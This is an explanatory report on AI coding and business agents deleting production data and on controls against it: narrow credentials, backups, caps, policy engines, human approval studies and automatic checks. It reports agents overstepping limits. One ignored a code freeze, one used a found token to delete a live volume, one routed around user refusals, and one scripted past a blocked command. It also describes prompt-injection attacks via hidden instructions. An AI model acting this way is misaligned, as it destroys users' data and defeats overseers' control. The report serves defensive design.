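Crane dates the deletion to the afternoon of Friday, April 24. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* gives the same date. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

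Crane feared that the data might be gone for good, and for more than 30 hours nobody at Railway could tell him whether it was. Railway later recovered all of it, according to Abdelwahab in the company's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable, but that Railway keeps additional copies at another site in case of disaster.

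The two accounts also disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens, but concedes that its token-creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's *Public API*, part of its current documentation, lists three types:

| Token | What it can reach | Limited to certain operations? |
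|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything its owner can access | Only by the owner's own permissions |
| Workspace | One workspace | No such limit listed |
| Project | One environment in one project | No such limit listed |

Each of them is partly right. PocketOS could have used a token with narrower access, but apparently not one limited to changing domains. If the domains belonged to the live site, a project token for that environment might still have let the agent delete the live volume.

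Railway's website has let users restore deleted volumes since August 2025 (Railway, 2025), but deletion requests sent by a program used to take effect immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, says these requests now also have a 48-hour grace period. This would have helped Crane, who contacted Railway within ten minutes. Abdelwahab says the change means the problem can't happen again, but the 48 hours would run out if an agent deleted data on a Friday afternoon and nobody noticed until Monday.

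### Why the instructions didn't stop the agents

A written instruction is part of the text a model reads before it writes its next request, but the database or hosting service receives only the request. It checks the credential and the command, and runs the command if both are valid. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's system treated the agent's request exactly as it would have treated one from a company's own deployment script.

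The instructions failed in different ways.

| Case | Instruction | Why it didn't prevent the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Change nothing during the freeze | The agent acted despite the freeze |
| DataTalks.Club | Delete only the new systems | The state file had changed, and Grigorev let the command run |
| OpenClaw | Suggest, but don't act | Compaction removed the instruction |
| PocketOS | Run no destructive Git commands unless asked | The agent deleted a volume, which isn't a Git command |

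Clearer instructions might have helped PocketOS, whose agent quoted a rule about Git, but not Yue, whose instruction was clear until the software removed it. A more capable model might follow instructions more reliably, but that isn't enough, because users can overrule its advice. Claude had advised Grigorev to keep his two projects separate, and he combined them anyway to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

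The agent's written "confession," which Crane cites to explain why it deleted the volume, is weak evidence because a model's explanation can be plausible without being correct. Replit's agent, for example, was wrong about whether its own platform could restore the data. The request and the token are better evidence and are enough to explain why the deletion succeeded.

Bytebase's *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* states, "A rule in a prompt is a request, not a lock." Bytebase sells database controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but all four cases support it. A freeze binds the agent only if the database, or a program that every command must pass through, enforces it.

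Like instructions, warnings may not stop an agent. Prisma, which makes database tools, explains that when a warning stopped an automated run, the error message named the option that would bypass it. An agent trying to finish its task could then use that option. Prisma has since stopped offering database resets at that point. Blocking individual commands is also unreliable. Grigorev mentions a post about a user who blocked the command for deleting files, and the agent then wrote a short Python program that deleted them.

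### Credentials that limit what an agent can do

A credential's blast radius is everything it can affect. A company can reduce it by limiting the operations the credential allows, the environment it works in, and the records or other resources it can reach. The system rejects any request outside these limits, regardless of the model's instructions.

The retailer's agent in the late-delivery complaint, for example, could have a credential that lets it read orders, save drafts and change an order's status, but only for customers with an open ticket. If it tried to delete the daughter's record, the platform would return an error. The agent could instead put the suspected duplicate on a list for a clerk.

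Limiting the token to domain changes would have stopped the PocketOS deletion most directly, because the token could not then have deleted volumes. Railway's project roles might have had a similar effect. According to Railway, an Editor can deploy software and change project settings but can't take destructive actions. An account token can do only what its owner may do. If PocketOS had created the token from a separate account with the Editor role, the deletion request should have failed, assuming that role was enough for managing domains.

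Railway also lets an agent connect without storing a token on the user's disk. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach. According to Railway's authentication guide, this method has three levels of access (viewer, member and admin), and access tokens expire after an hour. PolicyLayer, which sells controls for Model Context Protocol servers, lists `volume_delete` among the tools on Railway's server, so an agent could still delete a volume in a project the user had shared. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in claiming that an agent can't "go rogue" through the server because it offers only a fixed set of tools.

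A narrow credential also doesn't help if the agent can find a broader one. The PocketOS agent found the domain token, which nobody had given it for its task, in a file it could read. A company therefore has to keep other credentials off the machine where the agent runs, or at least out of files the agent can open.

### Separate environments and read-only access

Separate environments let an agent experiment on test data without touching live data, but only if the credentials are separate too. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the token also gave access to production. Grigorev has now put his new site in a separate Terraform project, but he keeps both sites in the same AWS account, so an agent with his full AWS access can still reach both. Separate accounts with separate credentials would prevent that.

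Copying an app can undo the separation without the user noticing. Under Replit's older database system, a copy of an app received the original's database address and password, so both apps used the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases on June 8, 2026.

Read-only access suits agents that only look things up or make recommendations. With it, Yue's agent could have suggested deletions but not made them. But "read-only" can refer to a session's mode or to an account's permissions. *Safe data access*, from Agno, a company that makes software for building agents, describes a database setting that starts each session in read-only mode. The setting blocks ordinary writes, but it's only a default and can be changed. The account's database permissions are the real limit, because an account without write permission can't change data even if the session's mode is changed.

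Agno recommends dividing the work among three agents. An analyst can read data but not change it. An engineer can also create tables, but only in its own area. A leader passes on requests and writes the answers, with no direct access to the database. Most questions go to the analyst, so few tasks involve an agent that can write to the database.

A coding tool can also offer a planning mode in which the agent isn't supposed to make changes, as Replit did after the SaaStr incident. The mode only protects data if the tool enforces it properly, and Crane quotes a member of Cursor's team who acknowledged "a critical bug" in how Cursor enforced its planning mode. A database account without write permission still protects the data if the tool has such a bug.

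### Backups the agent can't delete

Grigorev's automatic backups lacked the protection that Snowflake offers, and AWS's records of the request confirmed that the backups were deleted along with the database. He now exports copies to separate storage that keeps earlier versions of each file.

He also tests his backups. Every night, one program creates a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. Another checks that the database works by counting the rows in one table, then switches it off. This gives him a recent copy that he knows he can start, though the check could miss damage in other tables. The separate copies are also in the same AWS account, so an agent with full access to it might still be able to delete them.

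### Caps on records and spending

A cap limits how many records an agent can change, or how much money it can spend, before it has to stop. If OpenClaw had enforced a limit of 20 deletions per run, Yue would have lost 20 emails instead of more than 200.

The program that enforces the cap needs to count the records a command would affect before running it, because a single database command can delete one customer's record or every customer's. PocketOS lost its database to one request that deleted one volume, so a cap on requests or volumes would have prevented the loss only if it was set to zero.

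A cap on deletions per run doesn't limit total deletions. An agent that can delete 20 records per run and runs 12 times a day can delete up to 240 records a day until someone notices the problem. A second, daily cap limits deletions across all of a day's runs.

Spending limits work the same way. If the retailer let its agent issue refunds of up to €50 each and €500 a day, an agent that misread the refund policy could cost the company no more than €500 a day. The €50 limit would also send the €80 blender refund to a clerk, even if the customer was plainly entitled to it.

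### A policy engine and an example rule

A policy engine is a program outside the model that checks each tool call against written rules, then allows it, refuses it or passes it to a person. It often runs in a gateway, a program between the agent and the company's systems. PolicyLayer's gateway blocks deletion tools by default and can also limit how often an agent calls a tool.

The retailer could write a rule for deleting customer records in plain words:

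*The agent may delete anything in the test database except backups. In the live database, it may delete up to 10 records a day if the platform keeps each one for at least 30 days. A person must approve any other deletion. The agent may never delete a backup.*

In pseudo-code, the rule could look like this:

```
when the agent asks to delete something:
    items = look_up(request.ids)

    if any item is missing from the company's inventory:
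        refuse
    if any item is a backup:
        refuse
    if every item is in the test database:
        allow

    if every item has at least 30 days' retention
       and reserve(agent, today, number_of(items), limit = 10):
        allow

    otherwise:
        ask a person
```

The `look_up` step checks the company's own inventory to find where each item is, rather than relying on the agent, which may be guessing. The PocketOS agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The `reserve` step adds the number of items to the day's total only if the new total is 10 or below. If the agent has already deleted five records that day and asks to delete six more, the request goes to a person.

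The engine must check and update the total in a single step. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could both pass, much as the travel agent's flight and hotel bookings together exceeded its budget. The company must also keep the total outside the agent, like the list of used approval tokens.

This rule would still let the agent delete the daughter's record, because it's a single record that is kept for 30 days after deletion. The engine can't detect that two people share a name. It limits how many such mistakes the agent can make in a day and keeps each one reversible for 30 days.

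A policy engine also controls only the calls that pass through it. The PocketOS agent contacted Railway directly with a token it had found, so the request would have bypassed a gateway for its regular tools. To prevent this, the gateway should hold the credentials where the agent can't read them. The company can also block the agent's machine from contacting systems like Railway except through the gateway.

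### Salesforce's pattern for a delete request

Salesforce, which makes software for managing customer relationships, publishes *SafetyAndGuardrails*, sample code for an agent that deletes records. The code divides a deletion into four steps and combines written instructions with conditions that the platform enforces.

| Step | What the model does | What the code enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the record | Asks for the record's ID and saves it | The later steps use the saved ID |
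| Get confirmation | Asks the user, interprets the reply and sets a "confirmed" flag | The dependency check is unavailable until the flag is set |
| Check dependencies | Starts a workflow that counts the records depending on this one | Deletion is unavailable until the check has run and found none |
| Delete | Starts the deletion workflow | The deletion fails unless the agent's account has permission to delete |

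The conditions in the last column are stronger than instructions because the platform doesn't offer the model an action until its condition is true. The model therefore can't skip the dependency check. If the check finds three dependent records, the agent tells the user to contact an administrator.

The dependency check would have blocked the deletion of the daughter's record if she had ever placed an order and the workflow counted orders as dependent records. It would also block the deletion of many real duplicates, since both copies of a customer's record may have orders attached.

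The confirmation step can fail because the code checks a flag that the model sets after reading the user's reply. Salesforce deliberately accepts ordinary phrases such as "yes" or "proceed" instead of requiring exact wording. If a user answers "yes" to a different question and the model mistakes this for consent, the platform treats the deletion as confirmed. A button that sets the flag without going through the model would prevent this.

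The published conditions also don't check that the record being deleted is the one the workflow examined. If the model saved a different ID between the check and the deletion, the earlier result could still allow the deletion, unless another part of the program prevented the change. A safer version would store the ID with the result of the check and compare it with the ID of the record to be deleted before deleting anything.

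The sample code doesn't grant permission to delete, so an administrator has to give it to the agent's account separately. A company that wants its agent only to prepare deletions can withhold that permission. The deletion itself will then fail, even if the model has misread everything before it.

### Which controls fit which cases

The table below shows what each control would probably have done in the four cases if the company had set it up properly and the agent could not find another credential.

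| Control | Replit | DataTalks.Club | OpenClaw | PocketOS | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission to delete | Prevents the loss | Prevents the loss, but also the clean-up | Prevents the loss | Prevents the loss | A person has to make legitimate deletions |
| Credential for test systems only | Prevents the loss | Prevents the loss | Doesn't fit, since the task needs the real inbox | Prevents the loss | Someone has to move changes into production |
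| Read-only access | Prevents the loss, but the agent can't build the database | Prevents the loss, but the agent can't set up the site | Prevents the loss at no cost to the task | Prevents the loss, but may block the task | The agent can't complete work that changes data |
| Backup under another credential | Restores most data | Restores most data | Restores most emails | Restores most data | Storage and regular restore tests |
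| Cap of 20 items | Works if it counts records | Works if it counts cloud systems | Limits the loss to 20 emails | Doesn't help, since the agent deleted one volume | Large legitimate jobs stop partway |
| Policy engine | Works if it checks database commands | Works if it checks cloud commands | Works if it checks mail requests | Works only if it also covers direct requests to Railway | Someone has to maintain the rules |

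Removing the permission to delete would have prevented all four losses. Yue's agent didn't need that permission, because it was only supposed to make suggestions. Grigorev's agent had a legitimate reason to delete systems, so he would have had to give it a credential that covered the duplicates but not the course site, or delete the duplicates himself.

### What the controls cost

Some users want the access these controls remove. In *Go back to unified Database*, a thread on Replit's forum, ericgurr asked how to return to a single database because the agent could correct errors only in the development copy. In another thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user accepted the reasons for the separation but found it "a little annoying" while an app was changing quickly. One reply suggested connecting the live app to the development database, which would restore the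 arrangement that exposed Lemkin's data.

Separate environments also need upkeep. *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production* describes a developer who couldn't find a way to run the script needed to change the type of a column that already held live data. Replit has since automated many structural changes, but its publishing process still doesn't copy certain database functions, triggers or access permissions, so someone has to notice what is missing and add it by hand.

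A small company may find the strongest controls too much trouble, or may not have access to them. Grigorev says he would use separate AWS accounts if he had a team for each service, but considers them too much work for one person. Railway's *Environment RBAC* says administrators can restrict access to a production environment only on the Enterprise plan. In August 2026, Railway introduced groups that give members access only to selected projects. Its *Changelog #0303* (2026) says these are available only to customers who commit to a certain level of spending. PocketOS, which describes itself as a small business, might not have qualified for either.

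Narrow credentials also push people toward broader ones. On Railway's forum, in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, jjao had a workspace token that couldn't reach the necessary resources and was advised to use an account token, which worked. In *Token for GitHub Action*, martin-carlsson wanted to create test environments automatically and received similar advice. Both had legitimate tasks and were told to use the type of token that later allowed the PocketOS deletion.

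A platform can reduce the pressure to use overly broad tokens by naming the missing permission in its error message and letting an administrator grant just that permission for a few hours. If the message is only "not authorised", the quickest solution is a token that can do everything, which may stay on a laptop long after the task is finished.

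## What human approval catches and misses

The example rule for deletions asks a person about every case the policy engine can't settle. By then the agent has chosen an action and filled in its details, and the platform holds the request until somebody decides. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the company's developer documentation, shows how such an approval gate works for a support agent that can cancel orders:

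1. The developer marks the cancellation tool as needing approval.
2. When the model requests a cancellation, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool and saves the state of the run.
3. The company's application shows the request to a person and records whether they approve or reject it.
4. The agent continues the same run from the saved state.

The application can store that state, so the reviewer can answer hours later. A platform can also let the reviewer edit the request, for example to cancel one item instead of the whole order.

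### What a gate depends on

A gate prevents harm only if the harmful action reaches it, the reviewer refuses the action, and the refusal holds. If *g* is the share of harmful actions that reach the gate, *r* the share of those that reviewers refuse, and *h* the share of refusals that hold, then:

share of harmful actions stopped = *g* × *r* × *h*

With 90%, 50% and 95%, the gate stops 43% of harmful actions.

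Each factor has failed in practice. The PocketOS deletion never reached an approval gate, and Alexey Grigorev saw the command that deleted his course site and let it run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with a developer who had refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent then stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the developer couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals.

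The approved action also has to be the one that runs. If a manager approves a cancellation on Monday and the agent resumes on Tuesday, the parcel may already have left the warehouse. The platform should check the order again before acting, and ask for approval again if the request has changed.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

The largest published test of *r* comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one of Claude Code's permission prompts showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approval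 did no damage.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, a separate automatic check that blocks risky tool calls, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these.

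| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The experiment offers little evidence that people and software miss different things and so can cover for each other. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, about 5%, and using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the testers were answering every prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how people would do if they saw only the few requests that a classifier found doubtful.

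People also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had already described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which could explain part of the drop.

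### Approvals in daily use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Like the override rate for recommendations, that figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

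Users reject 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before it starts. They evidently read the plans and have opinions about them, but many of the rejections are probably from users who want the task done differently, which has nothing to do with safety. The rejection rate therefore doesn't show that people are 13 times better at spotting danger in a plan.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The flagging could also have picked out different kinds of session in each mode.

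Self-reports are more flattering. In a survey of 107 software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they skim, a fifth said they approve by default, and a third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee with a three-hour deadline described reading nothing.

### How far the result applies to business work

Anthropic sells the classifier that won the comparison. A week after publishing the results, it made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. The testers were paid to get through a coding task and had no customers or data of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read each request than a clerk who has to deal with the consequences of a mistake. The published results also cover only "clearly"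 dangerous commands, so they don't show how many harmless commands the classifier would have stopped or how well it handles ambiguous ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an earlier independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that the classifier missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported at the time.

In a reply on his blog, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts the main conclusion that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about a separate danger, hidden instructions in the material an agent reads.

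Two independent experiments come closer to office work, and people did much better in both. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) analysed results from 113 people outside the software industry who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and payments. Eleven actions were part of the assigned task, and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

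In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, from email, shared documents and procurement. Participants refused 45% of the unsafe requests when shown an ordinary approval prompt and 76% when shown the most informative version.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Unsafe requests | Share refused |
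|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 testers doing a coding task | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

These percentages aren't a fair ranking of interfaces or professions, because the test conditions differed. Participants in the two smaller experiments only had to review requests, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get something else done. Unsafe requests were also common in the smaller experiments, which gives people a reason to keep looking. In a company where one request in a thousand is harmful, the clerk is in a situation more like that of Anthropic's testers, so 60% or 76% looks optimistic. Nobody appears to have run an equivalent test on staff who approve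 real refunds or record deletions.

### Fewer gates

The usual advice is to ask for approval less often, so that people have attention left for the requests that matter, and the time reviews take supports this. *The most underrated AI investment*, an opinion column in Business Today, warns that a team that once reviewed 50 decisions a day may soon face 500. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median time per decision with the fullest prompt was 33 seconds. At that rate, 50 decisions take about half an hour and 500 take more than four and a half hours.

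Careful reviewers also refuse some legitimate requests. In the same experiment, participants approved 91.7% of legitimate requests with the ordinary prompt and 85.8% with the fullest one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the experiment's approval rates for unsafe and legitimate requests held in a company where 1 request in 100 is unsafe, the fullest prompt would stop about 31 more unsafe requests in every 10,000 requests. It would also block about 580 more legitimate ones and add roughly 47 hours of reading. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for status updates.

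The AWS guide *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk actions go ahead with a notification, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. Northeastern University's *Learning from Accountants* (2026) applies the same idea to invoice coding, which means assigning each invoice to the right account. It recommends leaving the clear cases to AI so that clerks can concentrate on the complicated ones.

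However, fewer prompts don't necessarily make people stricter. In one of Yan's groups, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than people who reviewed all 18. Eighteen prompts in a day may be too few for fatigue to matter, so reducing prompts might still help over a longer period.

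Another group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them during the day, when they were busy. They approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything individually. After adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20 percentage points less. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers after random assignment ended, which weakens the comparison, but the result does not support the idea that a company can fix approval by having staff write their own rules.

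### Approving a whole plan

A company can also replace several prompts with one. The retailer's clerk could approve "refund the shipping fee, send a replacement, email the customer" as a single plan instead of answering three requests. This lets her see how the steps fit together, which separate prompts wouldn't show.

Hossain and colleagues' main example shows what can go wrong without that view. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name look fine, so the reviewer approves the disclosure that the user had forbidden.

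Approving a plan at the start wouldn't have prevented this either, because the agent departed from the plan later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) says that experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. The platform has to make sure the agent follows the plan. It should list the permitted tools, records and recipients with the plan, and stop the agent again if a call falls outside the list.

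The timing of the checks matters too. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 48 people confirmed an agent's work either at intermediate points or only at the end. Intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. Catching an early mistake halfway saves redoing the later work that depends on it. The retailer could sensibly require one approval for the plan and a second just before the agent sends or deletes anything.

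### What an approval request should show

Reviewers can't refuse a harmful action if they never see it or can't tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

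Hossain and colleagues measured how much better prompts help by comparing four of them, with 20 people using each.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
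| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last version added none, but it put the user's original wording at the top and stated the combined effect in one place: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and the agent was about to send it to the auditor. After adjustment, this lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Better organisation may therefore help, but this is unproven. When the violation depended on a chain of several files, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with both the log and the last version.

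A clear summary can give reviewers false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check a record of an agent's steps. According to Hossain and colleagues, it found that a display that helped people find errors faster also made them falsely confident. Each statement in a request should therefore link to the record behind it.

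Sources disagree about whether an approval request should include the agent's reasons. AWS wants the reviewer to see the agent's reasoning along with the action, its likely impact and the history of the run. Hossain and colleagues build the request entirely from a trusted record of what the agent did, and leave out the agent's own account. The second approach seems a safer way to present the facts, since an agent that has misjudged a record will describe it wrongly. The agent's reasons can still help a reviewer find the mistake, provided the screen labels them as the agent's claims.

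Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether the user can undo the action and how.

Suppose the retailer's agent asks to delete the daughter's customer record. A bad request would read:

*Allow* `delete_record(id=48213)`*? Yes / No*

A better one would contain the following.

| Part | Text on the clerk's screen | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Delete customer record 48213 (Maria Lind) from the live database? | The pending tool call |
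| Original task | "Resolve the late-delivery complaint in ticket 7731." | The ticket, word for word |
| Agent's reason | Same name and address as record 48190 | The agent; nobody has checked it |
| Differences | Birth years 1961 and 1994; different email addresses | The platform's comparison of the records |
| Effect | The customer loses her account, and three orders lose their contact details | The platform's list of linked records |
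| Recovery | An administrator can restore the record for 30 days; its mailing-list entry needs separate repair | The platform's retention settings |
| Choices | Keep both records; delete 48213; ask the data team | The company's rules |
| If nobody answers by 5 p.m. tomorrow | Both records stay | The company's rules |

The birth years let the clerk refuse within seconds, and the original task shows that nobody had asked for a deletion. Both lines come from the company's own data. The clerk can choose "Keep both records" instead of a bare "No", because an agent that can't delete the record might try merging the two. That choice should rule out the merge as well, and the policy engine should enforce it. Salerno and colleagues make this distinction between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

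### Who approves, and what happens if nobody does

A good approval request still needs a reviewer who can act on it. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva argues that companies should name a responsible person and let that person stop an agent without penalty, since nobody will do so if it counts against them. Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer shouldn't benefit from the approval. A sales manager whose bonus depends on closed deals, for example, is a poor judge of an agent's discounts. They also suggest removing targets that reward speed, rotating reviewers between tasks, and giving a break or retraining to anyone who misses a planted error. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which a company could misuse in performance reviews.

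The reviewer also needs to know the work. A clerk who has never handled supplier payments can check that a bank account number is the right length, but can't judge whether a supplier would plausibly move its account abroad.

For the largest actions, a company can require a second approver. If each reviewer independently catches a share *p* of bad requests, two reviewers catch 1 − (1 − *p*)². Two people would catch about 84% at the 59.6% rate in Yan's experiment, but only about 25% at the 13.6% rate in Anthropic's, so a second approver adds little when each reviewer misses most bad requests. Even these figures assume independence, but a second approver who sees the first approval may check less carefully, and a misleading request can fool both. The second person should decide without seeing the first decision, and preferably check a different source, for instance by phoning the supplier on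 a number already on file.

Reviewers are also sometimes unavailable. OpenAI advises that a sensitive action should not go ahead if the review times out or no one is available to do it. AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default, and recording who decided, when and why. Without a rule for missed reviews, the agent may wait indefinitely, or a designer may be tempted to treat no response as approval, which would make the approval step work like Google's auto-applied recommendations.

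"No action" is a safe default for a deletion, a payment or a message to a customer, but not when delay would cause harm, such as when a fraudulent order is about to leave the warehouse. In that case, the company could authorise a smaller, reversible step in advance, such as holding the parcel, and leave the cancellation to a person.

### Approving actions or supervising outcomes

Some companies want to drop approval of individual actions and have people check results instead. A technology chief at the network supplier Extreme Networks argues in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* that clicking through every action becomes a ritual and doesn't create accountability. The article recommends that people judge outcomes, check that the agent stayed within its limits, and give feedback. The strongest reason for this is the volume of actions. *Risks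 and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster than people can review their actions and approval becomes a reflex long before any failure is visible.

The consultancy Deloitte reports that a client using its Zora AI agents now processes 92% of invoices without human involvement, and that the team is aiming for nearly 99%. Deloitte sells the service, and the figure measures how many invoices are processed without people, not how many are paid correctly. Many companies already limit human review. Gillespie (2026), writing for the automation company Zapier in *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*, reports a survey in which 45% of executives either reserved human oversight for high-stakes work or had none.

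TechRadar's article also contains an example that counts against its own position. An agent fixes a network fault at 4 a.m., and a person reads the logs in the morning and assumes that all is well. The outcome the reviewer checked was fine, but the logs don't show that the agent also made three other, broader changes. The article recommends setting tight permissions and keeping complete records before giving an agent more freedom, so outcome supervision depends on the controls that would have limited those changes.

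Mitchell and colleagues argue that checking outputs can't reliably catch an agent's errors, and that some errors are damaging or irreversible by the time anyone sees them. They want people involved while the agent is working. But they are just as critical of current approval prompts, which they think weaken reviewers' attention and skill. They answer the argument that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by saying that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise.

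The best field evidence on supervision comes from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment from August 2024 with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. In the experiment, 302 workers supervised an AI agent that answered simple enquiries. They took over when a chat was going wrong and also handled other chats themselves. The other 345 worked without the agent. Service was faster with the agent, and quality did not change materially.

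The takeovers had mixed results, according to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*. When the agent handed over a chat because it couldn't handle the enquiry, the worker maintained service quality. When the handover happened because the customer was already frustrated, the outcome was generally bad. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, says this is because angry customers are hard to win back, and workers who know this put in less effort. The experiment compared supervision with human service, not with approval of each reply, so it can't show which form of oversight is better. But it shows that a person who steps in after the harm is visible may be too late, even when nothing has been deleted.

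The choice therefore depends on whether someone can find a mistake while it is still easy to correct. A check the same evening is early enough for a wrong order status, but not for an email that discloses a customer's address. Anthropic similarly recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, even as it moves them away from approving each command.

Outcome supervision also needs a large enough sample. If a share *e* of an agent's actions is wrong and a person checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ, assuming the person recognises every error. If 1 action in 100 is wrong, checking 60 gives a 45% chance and checking 300 gives 95%. If 1 in 10,000 is wrong, even 300 checks give only a 3% chance. Sampling can reveal that an agent keeps misreading the refund policy, but it will almost certainly miss a single disastrous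 payment.

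## Automatic checks before an action runs

A program can check every tool call before it runs, whereas a person may check only a sample of an agent's work, and the program stays equally thorough over thousands of checks. But it can only use the information it receives, which differs between the main designs.

| Check | Input | Procedure | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session rule | What the agent has read so far, and where the next call sends data | Applies a written rule | Allows the call or asks a person | Overlooks a way out that nobody listed |
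| Inverse search | The call, the current data and a hand-written description of each tool | Looks for steps that would undo the call and scores them | Allows or refuses the call | Refuses legitimate requests that have no undo |
| Model classifier | The user's messages and the agent's calls | Compares the call with the user's request and a list of forbidden actions | Allows the call, or refuses it with a reason | Mistakes related consent for consent to this action |

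### Three abilities that are dangerous together

Looking up a customer's record, reading an email and sending a reply are each routine, but if one agent can do all three, an outsider may be able to trick it into giving away private data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison named this combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world.

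The attack, which Willison named prompt injection, works because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one sequence of text, and can't reliably identify who wrote which part. A stranger could email the retailer a complaint that includes a line telling the agent to look up other customers' addresses and add them to its reply. The agent may follow that line as if the retailer had written it.

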